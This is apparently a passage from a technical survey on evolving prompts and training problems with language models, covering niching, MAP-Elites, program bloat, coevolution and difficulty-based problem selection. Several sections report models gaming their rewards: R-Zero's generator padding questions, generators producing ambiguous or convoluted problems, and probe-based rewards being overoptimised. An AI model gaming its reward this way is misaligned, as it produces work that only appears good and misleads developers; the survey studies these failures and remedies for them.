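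Fitness sharing is a form of niching, which lets several kinds of candidate coexist. It would also limit the spread of a prompt with an inflated score, because each additional copy lowers the fitness of every copy. But variants of the same exploit count as different kinds if the distance measure separates them. A sharing radius that is too small protects rewordings, and one that is too large makes unrelated ideas compete. Comparing every pair in a population of 100 takes 4,950 comparisons per generation, which requires little compute with embeddings but a lot if a language model makes each one. R-Zero's repetition penalty is similar, but it subtracts from the reward instead of dividing it.

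Islands are separate populations that occasionally exchange candidates. If 100 prompts are split into five islands of 20, a prompt with an inflated score can take over its island in about six generations, but it can't reach the others until a copy migrates. *Centric selection* (2011) describes a model in which the spread through all the islands is the sum of S-shaped curves, one for each island. Rare migration gives the other islands time to develop alternatives, but it delays the spread of good prompts.

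*C-Evolve* (2025) uses islands to evolve groups of prompts and combines their answers by consensus. Variety helps directly there, since a prompt can be valuable for correctly answering questions that the others miss.

Small islands lose diversity to drift faster. If the time a population takes to become uniform stays proportional to its size, an island of 20 would take about 40 generations instead of 205. Goldberg and Deb warn that researchers easily underestimate drift when they credit a method with preserving separate kinds. Islands also don't correct a biased source of variation. If the same language model rewrites the prompts on every island, the islands may all end up with the same few forms even if they never exchange prompts.

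### Keeping the best candidate of each kind

MAP-Elites preserves variety by giving each kind of candidate its own place. The designer chooses some features, divides their possible values into a grid, and keeps only the best candidate in each cell. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy its candidate.
2. Mutate the copy.
3. Score the new candidate and measure its features to find the right cell.
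4. Keep it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the current occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

For maths prompts, a small grid might use length and whether the prompt asks for written steps. Suppose it contains three prompts, scored on 20 problems:

| | Under ten words | Ten words or more |
|---|---|---|
| No steps requested | 9 | empty |
| Steps requested | 13 | 15 |

Rewriting the prompt that scored 9 produces a longer prompt that also doesn't request steps and scores only 7. It fills the empty cell, although an ordinary search would probably have discarded it. Rewriting the prompt that scored 15 produces one that belongs in the same cell but scores 14, so the search discards it. Rewriting the prompt that scored 7, the weakest in the grid, then produces a short prompt that requests steps. This prompt scores 16, the best in the grid, and replaces the one that scored 13.

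A prompt with a false score of 20 takes only one cell at first, but it can stay there indefinitely because no prompt can beat its score without an exploit. Its descendants may also take other cells if the exploit still works after changes in length or style.

The search spends much of its effort on cells that may never contain anything useful, and the number of cells grows quickly with the number of features. Dividing each feature into ten ranges gives 100 cells for two features and a million for six. Even a modest grid may have cells that the rewriting model rarely fills.

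A poor choice of features can defeat the purpose. Suppose a developer sorts training problems by their setting and the size of their numbers:

| | Fewer than 50 animals or vehicles | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | 35 heads, 94 legs | 60 heads, 160 legs |
| Car park | 35 vehicles, 94 wheels | 60 vehicles, 160 wheels |

All four problems use the same pair of equations, even though they fill every cell and so look as varied as the grid allows. The duplicates are also hard to replace, because a problem that requires a new skill has to outscore one of them to enter. Sorting by solution method would put all four in one cell and leave room for other methods.

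For creative writing, useful features are harder to define. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) cites QDAIF, a related method in which a language model assesses what kind of text each candidate is. This avoids writing a formula for something like tone, but the model's mistakes then carry over to the grid. If the model puts two versions of the same story in different cells, the search keeps both.

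Before building a grid around a feature of the training problems, a developer can test whether that feature matters. They can train the solver on problems from one cell, then measure how much it improves on that cell and on a neighbouring one. If training on problems set on farms helps just as much with problems set in car parks, the grid doesn't need separate rows for the two settings.

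## Why do evolved programs and prompts grow longer?

Evolved programs usually start small, and most have to grow before they can solve the problem. Bloat is growth without a matching gain in fitness. In genetic programming, the average program size in a population often stays level for some generations and then rises quickly while fitness barely changes. The extra code takes time to run, makes the programs harder to understand and may make them perform worse on new data. A bloated prompt has similar drawbacks, since the model has to process the extra words on every use.

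### Inactive code

Researchers noticed early on that they could delete parts of an evolved program without changing its output. For example, the program

x + 0 × (a long expression)

returns x whatever the long expression contains. If the program has 25 parts and 21 of them belong to the long expression, a crossover that replaces a random part has an 84% chance of doing no harm. Crossover usually makes a working program worse, so programs padded with inactive code leave more undamaged offspring, and the padding spreads.

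*Dynamic limits for bloat control in genetic programming* (Silva and Costa, 2009) reviews the evidence for this and five other explanations. Terence Soule and James Foster tried a crossover that kept offspring only if they scored higher than their parents. Harmless changes then had no advantage, and programs grew much less. Sean Luke instead marked the inactive code and excluded it from crossover, so it could no longer protect anything. The amount of inactive code fell, but programs kept growing because of code that affected the result and was longer than necessary, such as x + x − x. Protection therefore explains only part of the growth in tree-shaped programs.

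Inactive code could also cause growth through removal bias. Crossover can remove a branch harmlessly only if the branch fits inside the inactive region, but the replacement can be any size. Harmless crossovers therefore tend to add more code than they remove. Consistent with this, Soule found substantial growth with a crossover that kept offspring as fit as their parents, as well as fitter ones.

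Langdon found in *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* that crossover stopped being disruptive once programs had about a million parts. That fits the idea that programs grow because inactive code protects them from disruption, but Luke explains the growth without inactive code. Changes deep in a tree tend to affect the output less, and larger trees have deeper parts.

### More long versions than short ones

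There are usually more long programs than short ones that do the same thing. For example, if different groupings count separately, the programs that add one x to some number of zeros include one with no zeros, two with one zero (x + 0 and 0 + x), six with two and 20 with three. All of them return x and get the same score.

Langdon and Poli argue in *Fitness Causes Bloat* that once a search stops finding better programs, it mostly finds new versions of the ones it already has. If it picks among these versions without regard to length, it will usually pick long ones, because there are more of them. In *The Evolution of Size and Shape*, Langdon, Soule and colleagues attribute bloat under common kinds of variation mainly to this exponential increase in the number of programs as length grows.

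Langdon and Poli compared runs with and without selection for fitness and found that selection caused the growth. But Silva and Costa point out that every explanation predicts this, because inactive code and the other proposed causes matter only if selection favors some programs over others. Langdon and Poli also found the same growth with mutation, which is more informative because an explanation based only on crossover can't account for it.

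The growth can be modest. *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018) proves that, for a simple mutation-only algorithm on two artificial problems, bloat enlarges programs only by a factor that rises slowly with problem size.

### Crossover bias

Standard crossover swaps branches between two programs, so it leaves their average size unchanged but can make their sizes more unequal. If two programs have 7 parts each and one swaps a 5-part branch for a single part, the results have 3 and 11 parts. *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and Dignum, 2006) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that repeated swaps push a population toward a distribution of sizes in which very small programs are much more common than large ones.

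Very small programs can rarely solve the problem, so selection discards them and the average size rises. Crossover then makes more small programs, and the process repeats. Consistent with this explanation, populations that start with many small programs bloat more easily. A limit on size can even speed up early growth, because it increases the proportion of small programs. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) adds that bloat is worse if crossover spreads out program sizes before selection begins.

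### The size equation

The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, separates growth caused by selection from growth caused by variation. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) gives it for any measurable trait. For length, the change in the average from one generation to the next is

Cov(length, fitness) / mean fitness + the average change made by variation,

where the second average gives more weight to parents with more offspring. The covariance is positive if longer candidates tend to score higher. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the same equation and notes that selection raises the average of any trait that correlates positively with fitness.

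Suppose four equally useful prompts have 20, 40, 60 and 80 words, and a grader with a slight preference for length gives them 6.0, 6.2, 6.4 and 6.6 out of 10. The average length is 50 words and the average score is 6.3. To get the covariance, multiply each prompt's distance from the average length by its distance from the average score, then average the results:

(9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5.

With roulette-wheel selection, the average length is expected to rise by 5/6.3, or about 0.8 words, in one generation. The growth continues only while variation keeps producing prompts of different lengths.

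The same preference has a much larger effect in tournaments. If the algorithm draws two different prompts and copies the one with the higher score, the 80-word prompt wins half the tournaments and the 20-word prompt wins none. The winners average 66.7 words, a rise of almost 17. A preference one-tenth as strong would have the same effect, because the order of the scores wouldn't change.

Standard crossover doesn't change the average length, so the second term is zero on average and any growth must come from selection. A language model that rewrites prompts can change the average length. If it adds five words to every prompt, the average in the example rises by 5.8 words under roulette-wheel selection, and only 0.8 of those words come from the grader's preference.

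The equation doesn't distinguish bloat from useful growth. Longer prompts may score higher because they contain information the model needs, so a developer has to check whether performance improves on a measure that doesn't reward length.

### Questions that kept getting longer

Yu and colleagues measured growth in R-Zero, where one model learns to write questions that divide another model's answers. Their own method, R-Few, adds a few human-written examples. They tracked three properties of the questions during training:

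- Diversity, based on how many different two-word sequences the questions contained.
- Length, in words.
- Difficulty, as the percentage that Qwen3-8B-Base answered incorrectly, with Gemini 2.5 Pro supplying the reference answers.

Under R-Zero, the diversity score fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, then rose again as the questions became much longer. Longer texts contain more distinct word pairs, so Yu and colleagues attribute the recovery mostly to length. Comparing excerpts of equal length would avoid this problem. Under R-Few, both diversity and length stayed stable.

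Yu and colleagues describe the growth as reward hacking because they think the generator used wordiness to make its questions seem more varied or difficult. R-Zero doesn't reward length directly, but extra words could raise a question's reward by making it look less like others in the batch, which would reduce the repetition penalty, or by confusing the solver enough to divide its answers. Either effect would create the positive covariance in the size equation. Although R-Zero has no population, its average question length should respond similarly to that covariance.

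Qwen3-8B-Base got more questions wrong as training went on, under both methods. Yu and colleagues say that R-Zero's questions became harder primarily because they were longer, not because they needed deeper reasoning. The measurements are consistent with this but don't establish it. R-Few's questions became harder without getting longer, though length could still have contributed to the difficulty under R-Zero. A long question may also be ambiguous, and if Gemini misreads it, the test counts a correct answer as a failure. Testing the same model on R-Zero's questions and on shorter versions with the same mathematics would show how much of the difficulty came from length.

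It is also unclear which part of R-Few kept the questions short. The human examples may have shown the generator a normal length, but R-Few also first trains the generator to use the required format, which could have had the same effect.

### Length in prompt optimisers

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Loss, No Gain*, compared prompt length with performance during optimisation. Their method, GRACE, improves a single prompt instead of a population:

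1. A language model reads three questions that the prompt got right and three that it got wrong, then revises the prompt.
2. GRACE keeps the revision only if it scores higher on a separate validation set.
3. After five rejections in a row, the language model compresses the prompt by merging repeated points and turning rules about specific cases into general advice.

On TREC, a question-classification test, the best-performing prompts in two runs were often the longest up to or around that point, so some of the growth was useful. At several points, however, compression shortened the prompt without reducing performance. In two runs without compression, prompts kept getting longer while performance stagnated, which meets the definition of bloat.

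Shi and colleagues found that the extra text increasingly dealt with individual cases. On a task of judging whether one statement follows from another, the first three revisions raised the validation score from 89.3% to 94.6%. Two further revisions added rules about details such as conditional statements and references, and the score fell to 92.9% and then 91.1%. Compression produced a much shorter prompt that scored 94.6% again, and a later revision of it reached 96.4%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 56 questions, where one answer changes the score by about 1.8 points, so this example shows how the process works but is only weak evidence of its benefit.

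How prompts are rewritten seems to affect how long they grow. According to Shi and colleagues, EvoPrompt often produces short prompts. Its language model combines and rephrases prompts without being shown where they failed. A model that is shown failed cases may add a rule to fix each one. Unnecessary additions may also explain why Auto Evol-Instruct got worse after too many steps.

### Penalising length

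Parsimony pressure subtracts a penalty for size from each candidate's score:

new fitness = score − c × length.

The difficulty is choosing c. The table applies two penalties to the four prompts from the earlier example, plus a blank prompt that scores 5.2:

| Words | Score | Penalty of 0.01 per word | Penalty of 0.05 per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
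| 60 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| 80 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

A length penalty of 0.01 exactly cancels the grader's preference among the four original prompts. With a penalty of 0.05, the blank prompt scores highest. In genetic programming, too large a penalty similarly makes the population converge on tiny, useless programs. Charging for the length of answers did similar damage in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market.

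A program can set the penalty from the population by recalculating

c = Cov(length, score) / variance of length

in every generation. For the four original prompts, this gives 5/500, or 0.01. Selection then has no effect on average length under roulette-wheel selection, but growth caused by rewriting continues. If the language model adds five words to every prompt, keeping the average at 50 would require a penalty of about 0.049 per word, which is already enough for the blank prompt to win. It would be safer to change the rewriting instruction.

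A gentler rule prefers the shorter candidate only when two scores are equal. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) proves that even this rule can do harm on an artificial problem where a program must gain several parts before its score improves, because the rule removes the first parts before the rest can be added. A prompt could have the same problem if a worked example helps only once it is complete. The ties that trigger the rule are common when the evaluator uses few questions. The paper's remedy is a crossover that joins two whole parents, which can add many parts at once.

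Silva and Costa use a limit on program size that rises only when a program exceeding it is the best so far. On four test problems, limiting tree depth this way produced significantly smaller programs than a standard fixed limit, with similar fitness. Limiting the number of parts worked less reliably.

### What applies to prompts

Inactive code protects a program because crossover changes only one part of it. A language model that rewrites a whole prompt can change any sentence, so padding doesn't protect the useful ones in the same way. Padding may also affect the model's output, as GPT-5 Mini's response to trivia showed. Protection is more plausible when a method edits small pieces at random. PromptQuine edits this way, but it only deletes words, so it can't make prompts longer.

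Crossover bias doesn't apply to whole rewrites either, because it depends on swaps that preserve the parents' combined length. A language model can combine two prompts into one that is longer or shorter than both.

Langdon and Poli's argument partly applies to prompts. An instruction has more long paraphrases than short ones, and a search that has stopped improving may drift among them. But a language model doesn't sample all paraphrases evenly. The number of long paraphrases matters only if the model is likely to write them, which depends on its tendencies and the instructions it receives.

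The size equation applies to any prompt population, however the model rewrites the text. A neutral run, in which parents are chosen at random, can separate its two terms. In genetic programming, bloat normally disappears in such a run, though Silva and Costa note an exception for operators that themselves lengthen candidates. A language model that adds a rule after every failure may be such an operator. If prompts still grow under random selection, the rewriting step needs to change, for example by asking for deletions as often as additions. If they grow only under normal selection, the developer should check whether the evaluator is rewarding length itself or the added text improves the prompts.

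## What does selecting training problems for difficulty actually select?

A solver learns most from problems it sometimes gets wrong, so a fixed set becomes less useful as the solver improves. Evolving the problems too can keep them difficult. But the evaluator measures difficulty by counting the solver's failures, and a solver can also fail because a question is ambiguous or its answer key is wrong. Selecting for difficulty can therefore favour invalid problems as well as hard ones.

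### Test cases that evolve

In *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) evolved solvers and problems against each other. The solvers were sorting networks, fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are out of order. The aim was a short network that could sort any 16 numbers. The shortest one known at the time, found in 1969, used 60 comparisons.

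At first, Hillis scored each network on a random sample of lists. After a few generations, almost all the viable networks could sort most of the lists, so their scores barely differed. The best network from these runs needed 65 comparisons, no better than a general method from 1962.

Hillis then added a second population, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 lists, and its fitness was the number that a network failed to sort. When networks with the same flaw became common, lists that exposed the flaw scored well and spread, so the networks could no longer succeed without fixing it. With parasites, the best network used 61 comparisons. Hillis reports that these runs were consistently better and faster and kept progressing after tens of thousands of generations, while runs without parasites tended to get stuck after a few hundred.

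These parasites had an advantage over questions written by a language model. Every list of numbers has a correct order, so a parasite could score only by exposing a real fault in a network.

### How coevolution fails

In coevolution, two populations determine each other's fitness. *Caring versus Sharing*, by Cartlidge and Bullock, describes several ways this can go wrong. One is disengagement, where one population wins every contest. Its members then all have perfect scores and their opponents all score zero, so selection can't favor any individual over others in its population, and both populations drift.

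They showed this with two populations of strings of ones and zeros, where the string with more ones won each contest. Mutation favoured ones in the parasites but not in their opponents, the hosts. In a typical run, the parasites got so far ahead that the populations were disengaged from about generation 250 to 500. During that time, both lost most of their progress and drifted back to the proportions that mutation alone would produce, 75% ones for the parasites and 50% for the hosts.

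Coevolving populations can also cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Candidates compete only against current opponents, so a population can lose a defence it no longer needs and have to evolve it again later. A related failure is over-specialisation, where a candidate beats its current opponents but loses to most others.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found both cycling and over-specialisation when a language model wrote the candidates. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and mutated programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. The researchers first ran a separate search against each of 294 programs written by people. Of these human programs, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one evolved program, but the average evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them.

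They then ran searches in rounds, each evolving a new program against the winners of earlier rounds. The programs became better at beating human opponents they had never faced. When each search used up to ten previous winners instead of only the latest one, the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles fell by 77%.

The searches also converged unexpectedly. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the evolved programs' results against human opponents became more alike, although their code stayed as varied as before. The trend was weak and appeared only when Kumar and colleagues combined many runs. Comparing the code alone would not have revealed it, much as R-Zero's penalty for similar wording did not catch differently worded questions that required the same skill.

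### Rewarding opponents that sometimes lose

Parasites usually earn more fitness the more often they win. To prevent disengagement, Cartlidge and Bullock instead gave each parasite a fitness of

2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where x is its win rate divided by that of the best parasite in its generation. The setting λ, between 0.5 and 1, is the value of x that earns the highest fitness. The table shows the fitness for several values of x:

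| | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.75 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| λ = 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |

In a repeat of the typical run with the same random numbers, changing λ from 1 to 0.75 at generation 250 kept the populations engaged. The hosts kept improving because some of them could still win.

A low λ can also hold the populations back, since it rewards parasites for being beatable. In *Dynamically adapting parasite virulence to combat coevolutionary disengagement*, Cartlidge (2008) found that rewarding every win was never the best choice in this simple task with small populations, even when mutation favoured neither side. Adjusting λ during the run worked under a wider range of conditions than any fixed value.

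Variety alone doesn't keep populations engaged. In another game, Cartlidge and Bullock tried a form of fitness sharing, and the hosts split into two groups of specialists, each with no defense against half of the parasites' strategies. With λ at 0.5 and no sharing, the hosts became generalists. Training problems can likewise cover many topics and still all be too easy.

At λ = 0.5, the formula becomes 4x(1 − x), which has the same shape as learnability, p(1 − p). Learnability always peaks when the solver succeeds half the time, but x is a parasite's win rate relative to the best parasite's. If the best parasite beats 40% of its opponents, fitness is highest for parasites that beat 20%.

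### What learnability measures

Learnability also follows from how reinforcement learning updates a solver. Under the r − V rule, the average reward V equals the solver's success rate p, so a correct answer gets a push of 1 − p and a wrong one gets −p. The average squared push is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A problem has no effect on training if the solver always succeeds or always fails, because every push is then zero. The average squared push is largest when the solver succeeds half the time.

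Learnability therefore measures how strongly a problem changes the solver, but not whether the change is an improvement. *CompassPlay* (2026) makes the related objection that problems with the same success rate can exercise different skills and contribute differently to the performance a developer wants. Its method rewards a new problem if training on it would change the solver's weights in a similar direction to training on a reference set.

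### An evolving archive of maths problems

Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, select problems for learnability while the solver trains. Their method, DéjàQ, uses MAP-Elites to keep high-scoring problems in each of eight settings, such as personal life, economics and the environment. The archive starts with grade-school problems from GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates whose numbers can be changed. The same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solves the problems and writes new ones:

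1. The program picks a high-scoring problem as the parent and a setting whose stored problems score poorly.
2. The model rewrites the parent to fit that setting.
3. The solver attempts the new problem K times, and the program compares its answers with the reference answer.
4. The new problem enters the archive only if its learnability is higher than that of the problem it would replace.

Meanwhile, the solver trains on problems from the archive, with learnable and recent ones appearing more often.

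The model has three ways to rewrite a problem. In one example, fog takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles wide, so crossing the whole city takes 2,048 minutes. The setting mutator turns this into a scientific experiment with the same numbers and answer. The distractor mutator adds an irrelevant sentence about fog creeping over the rooftops. The symbolic mutator changes the mathematics, and the model works out a new answer. In the symbolic version, the fog's speed starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes and "decreases uniformly" to half that by the far side of the city, and the reference answer is 384 minutes.

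Röpke and colleagues present this as an ordinary example, but it can be read in two ways. The answer is 384 minutes if the speed falls steadily over time, and about 399 minutes if it falls steadily over distance.

DéjàQ estimates learnability as

K/(K − 1) · p̂(1 − p̂),

where p̂ is the fraction of attempts that match the reference answer. The first factor corrects an underestimate. Suppose the solver has a 50% chance of solving a problem and makes two attempts. Half the time exactly one attempt succeeds and p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.25. Otherwise it is 0, so the average is 0.125. Multiplying by 2/(2 − 1) gives the true value, 0.25.

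Several safeguards limit errors and repetition:

- Problems that have already gone through many rewrites are less likely to become parents.
- The program regularly replaces a small share of the archive with clean seed problems.
- It rejects rewrites whose wording is too close to the parent's.
- It repeatedly multiplies stored scores by 0.95 and measures them again when the solver trains on the problem.

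The last safeguard repeatedly lowers stored scores, because a problem that the solver had mastered could otherwise keep its old score and block better ones. Ten reductions lower a score of 0.286 to 0.171, which makes the problem easier to replace. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, also warn that stored problems suited to a weaker solver become too easy. They propose reassessing them periodically but don't test this.

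### Did the solver improve?

Röpke and colleagues compared DéjàQ with training on randomly chosen seed problems. They also tested a version of the archive without rewriting, so it could select only among seed problems. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| | GSM-Symbolic | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | MATH-500 | Unusual problems by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 | 86.6 |
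| Random seed problems | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 | 81.6 |
| Archive without rewriting | 87.6 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 | 79.6 |
| DéjàQ, setting mutator only | 94.1 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| DéjàQ, all three mutators | 94.1 | 83.7 | 65.5 | 69.6 | 89.0 |

Training on random seed problems made the model worse on all five tests, so the starting model is a fairer comparison. DéjàQ clearly beat the starting model on the first two tests. Its gains on MATH-500 and GPT-5's problems are smaller than the margins of error, which are about 4 points and 3 points respectively. The number of test questions alone would produce margins of about that size, so they probably don't cover differences between training runs.

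Selecting for learnability helped only when the problems were also rewritten. The archive without rewriting used the same scores as DéjàQ, but it did about as well as random choice on four of the tests and worse on the problems with two extra clauses.

### How invalid problems score well

Röpke and colleagues expected malformed or unsolvable problems to get low learnability scores and so drop out of the archive. This works for some invalid problems but not for others. Suppose the solver makes eight attempts at each problem:

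| Problem | Answers that match the key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and the solver succeeds half the time | 4 | 0.286 |
| Valid, but now easy | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong answer key, and the solver is always right | 0 | 0 |
| Missing information, so the solver guesses | 1 | 0.125 |
| Wrong answer key that matches a common mistake | 2 | 0.214 |
| Two readings, and the solver usually picks the one in the key | 5 | 0.268 |

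As with R-Zero's reward, an ambiguous problem that splits the solver's answers evenly gets the highest possible score, which is 0.286 with eight attempts.

Training can then increase the invalid share of the archive even if the model writes no more invalid problems. Suppose it writes 100 valid problems and 25 ambiguous ones. Before training, 40 of the valid problems and 10 of the ambiguous ones score above 0.2, so 20% of the high scorers are invalid. After training, the solver has mastered most of the valid problems, so only 10 of them still score above 0.2. But 10 ambiguous problems may also still score above 0.2, because better arithmetic doesn't settle what an unclear question means. That would make half of the high scorers invalid.

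If the solver trains on an ambiguous problem often enough, it may learn which reading the answer key uses, and the problem's score will fall. But the model keeps writing new problems, and some of those will be ambiguous too.

### The evidence on invalid problems

To measure this, Röpke and colleagues evolved the archive for 100 rounds with the model's weights fixed, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each new problem was valid. They did this with the starting model and with each model that DéjàQ had trained. These are the shares of invalid problems:

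| | Starting model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Setting mutator only | 22.2% | 35.7% |
| All three mutators | 43.7% | 36.6% |

With the starting model, problems with higher learnability were less likely to be invalid, as the researchers had expected. After training, problems with higher learnability were more likely to be invalid. The reversal occurred even with all three mutators, where the overall share of invalid problems had fallen.

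Röpke and colleagues suggest that problems that are both new and correct become harder to write as the solver gets stronger, so invalid ones make up more of what remains. The effect of ambiguity could add to this. Their comparison can't separate the two explanations, because the trained model both wrote and solved the problems.

Another of their experiments gives some evidence that selection contributed. They rewrote each of 200 seed problems up to ten times in succession without selecting for learnability, much like a neutral run. The trained models produced fewer invalid problems than the starting model, and the invalid share did not rise significantly with more rewrites. With the setting mutator, the trained model therefore wrote fewer invalid problems than the starting model when there was no selection, but more when the archive chose the parents. The evidence is imperfect because some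 chains ended early when the model's output had the wrong format, which removed faulty rewrites from the count.

The judge, GPT-5 mini, may also have labeled some difficult but valid problems invalid because it misread them or got them wrong. If the problems most learnable for the trained model were also the hardest to judge, such mistakes would exaggerate the reversal. People could check a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring problems to see whether this happened.

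DéjàQ improved the solver over 500 training steps despite the invalid problems. A longer run could be worse, because the reversal makes the problems in the search less reliable as the solver gets stronger.

### Checking validity before rewarding difficulty

A more direct remedy is to reward difficulty only after a problem passes a separate check. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (Lai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to write each problem with its answer. The generator's reward is 0 if the pair fails the check and 1 minus the solver's success rate if it passes.

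They first used integrals, where a program can check a proposed answer by differentiating it. For the first 50 training steps, the generator mainly learned to write valid pairs, whose share rose from 31% to 65%. The solver's success rate on valid pairs also rose, from 36% to 42%, so these pairs were not yet getting harder. By step 200, 76% of the pairs were valid, and the solver's success rate on those had fallen to 18%.

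The solver then trained on problems that had passed the check. These are the percentages of test integrals that it solved in one attempt, with R-Zero and the new method each running for three rounds:

| | Competition | Qualifier | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| R-Zero | 30.5 | 62.0 | 51.0 |
| Generator with validity check | 51.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 |

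R-Zero did worse than ordinary training on all three tests. The generator with the validity check also learned from textbook problems and examples of how to write new ones, so the check may explain only part of its lead.

Most word problems have no exact check of this kind. For general maths, Lai and colleagues used simple rules and a language model to judge whether problems were valid. The solver's average score rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, and it beat R-Zero on every test except GSM8K. This suggests that an imperfect check can still help, but a language model may accept an ambiguous question if it finds only one reading.

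### Valid problems can still be poor

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, could check every solution exactly because their solver proved theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. For each theorem that the solver hadn't yet proved, a generator wrote a related but simpler one for practice. The generator received no reward for a practice theorem if the solver never proved it or if it was among the easiest 30% in the batch. For the remaining practice theorems, the reward was higher when the solver succeeded less often.

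With only this reward, the generator produced increasingly convoluted theorems. Eventually, more than 80% had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or", and the conclusions became very long. A computer could check the proofs, but training on these theorems didn't help the solver prove its target theorems.

The researchers then multiplied the reward by a language model judge's score for relevance and clarity. This kept the share of "or" conclusions close to the share in the original theorems. They estimate that, in the long run, the solver would prove 7% more of the theorems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. They had improved the judge's instructions by reading theorems generated during a long trial run and adding which flaws to mark down. The result therefore doesn't show how well the judge would detect a flaw they hadn't seen.

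The solver's training method can also cause something like disengagement. Bailey and colleagues found that one method made the solver's attempts much less varied. If nearly all attempts at a theorem are the same, the solver usually proves it every time or never, so few theorems have the intermediate success rate that the generator needs as a signal.

### Predicting difficulty without running the solver

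Measuring a problem's difficulty requires many attempts, and one attempt at a software task can take tens of minutes. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) therefore train a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations as it processes a problem. The probe predicts whether the problem is at the "learnable frontier", which for maths and coding means the solver would succeed in one to three of eight attempts.

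The probe learns from problems the solver has already attempted. A generator then trains with the probe's score as its reward and a fixed penalty for invalid problems. The language model that the probe reads stays frozen, so the generator can raise its reward only by writing different problems.

The probes were weak classifiers, with balanced accuracy between 59% and 66%, where guessing would give 50%. Selecting problems with such a probe might easily have produced ones that scored well only on the probe, so the researchers ran the real solver on fresh problems after training. For coding, the share in the target range roughly doubled, from 10.1% to 20.0% with a small solver and from 5.3% to 12.6% with a larger one. Using the small solver's real results as the reward reached only 14.0%, despite requiring more than twice as many attempts.

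The checks also found signs of overoptimisation. Nearly three-quarters of the coding problems for the small solver were now about putting items in order. Wolf and colleagues tried two remedies. One used two probes and took the lower score. The other collected problems that the probe had wrongly rated as useful, trained a second probe to reject them, and again took the lower score:

| Reward | In target range | Most common topic |
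|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.1% | 31.8% |
| One probe | 20.0% | 73.5% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 68.5% |
| Second probe trained on the first one's mistakes | 15.3% | 32.1% |

Training on the first probe's mistakes restored the original range of topics and kept about half of the improvement, but that result comes from a single run. When the second probe supplied the whole reward, the generator wrote very easy problems, and the solver got 89% of them right in all eight attempts.

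In the software tests, the generator inserted bugs into existing programs and the solver tried to fix them. The solver had up to three attempts at each bug, and the target was for some but not all of them to succeed. On projects the generator had trained on, the share of bugs in the target range rose only from 22% to 27%, while the share that the solver never fixed rose from 17% to 55%. The generator had mostly replaced bugs that were too easy with bugs that were too hard, though restoring the original code would always fix them.

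For maths, Wolf and colleagues checked answers by having two other models solve each problem twice, and used only problems where all four answers agreed. This should remove many ambiguous questions, but some can still pass if both models consistently choose the same reading while the weaker solver switches between two.

All of these experiments targeted a solver with fixed weights. If the solver were also training, problems would get easier for it, so the probe's predictions would become outdated and the probe would need new solver results.

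### Refreshed scores, clean seeds and trained generators

DéjàQ's refreshed scores and clean seed problems are largely untested as remedies. Every version that Röpke and colleagues compared used both, so their results don't show how much these safeguards help.

Refreshing scores can't remove an ambiguous problem, because the solver will again give a mixture of answers. It could increase the share of invalid problems, since it lowers the scores of valid problems that have become easy. Clean seeds replace invalid problems, but they may not stay long. A seed problem that the solver gets right 94% of the time has a learnability of only 0.056, so almost any ambiguous rewrite would replace it.

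Röpke and colleagues recommend training the generator as well, which DéjàQ doesn't do directly. Other experiments have tested this on generators without an evolving archive. In OpenSIR, where one model writes and solves problems, Kwan and colleagues found that without generator training, the solver's success rate fell from 72% to 65%, further from their 70% target, and its variation during training rose from about 4 points to 17. Bailey and colleagues found that a solver quickly mastered the kinds of theorems an untrained generator produced.

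Those two results concern difficulty, not validity. R-Zero shows that training a generator for difficulty alone isn't enough, since the reference answers to its problems became less accurate over successive rounds. In the integral experiment, the share of valid problems rose because the generator received no reward for invalid ones. A DéjàQ archive could apply the same rule by assigning zero fitness to any problem that fails a validity check, however learnable it is.

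## How much of the best score is luck?

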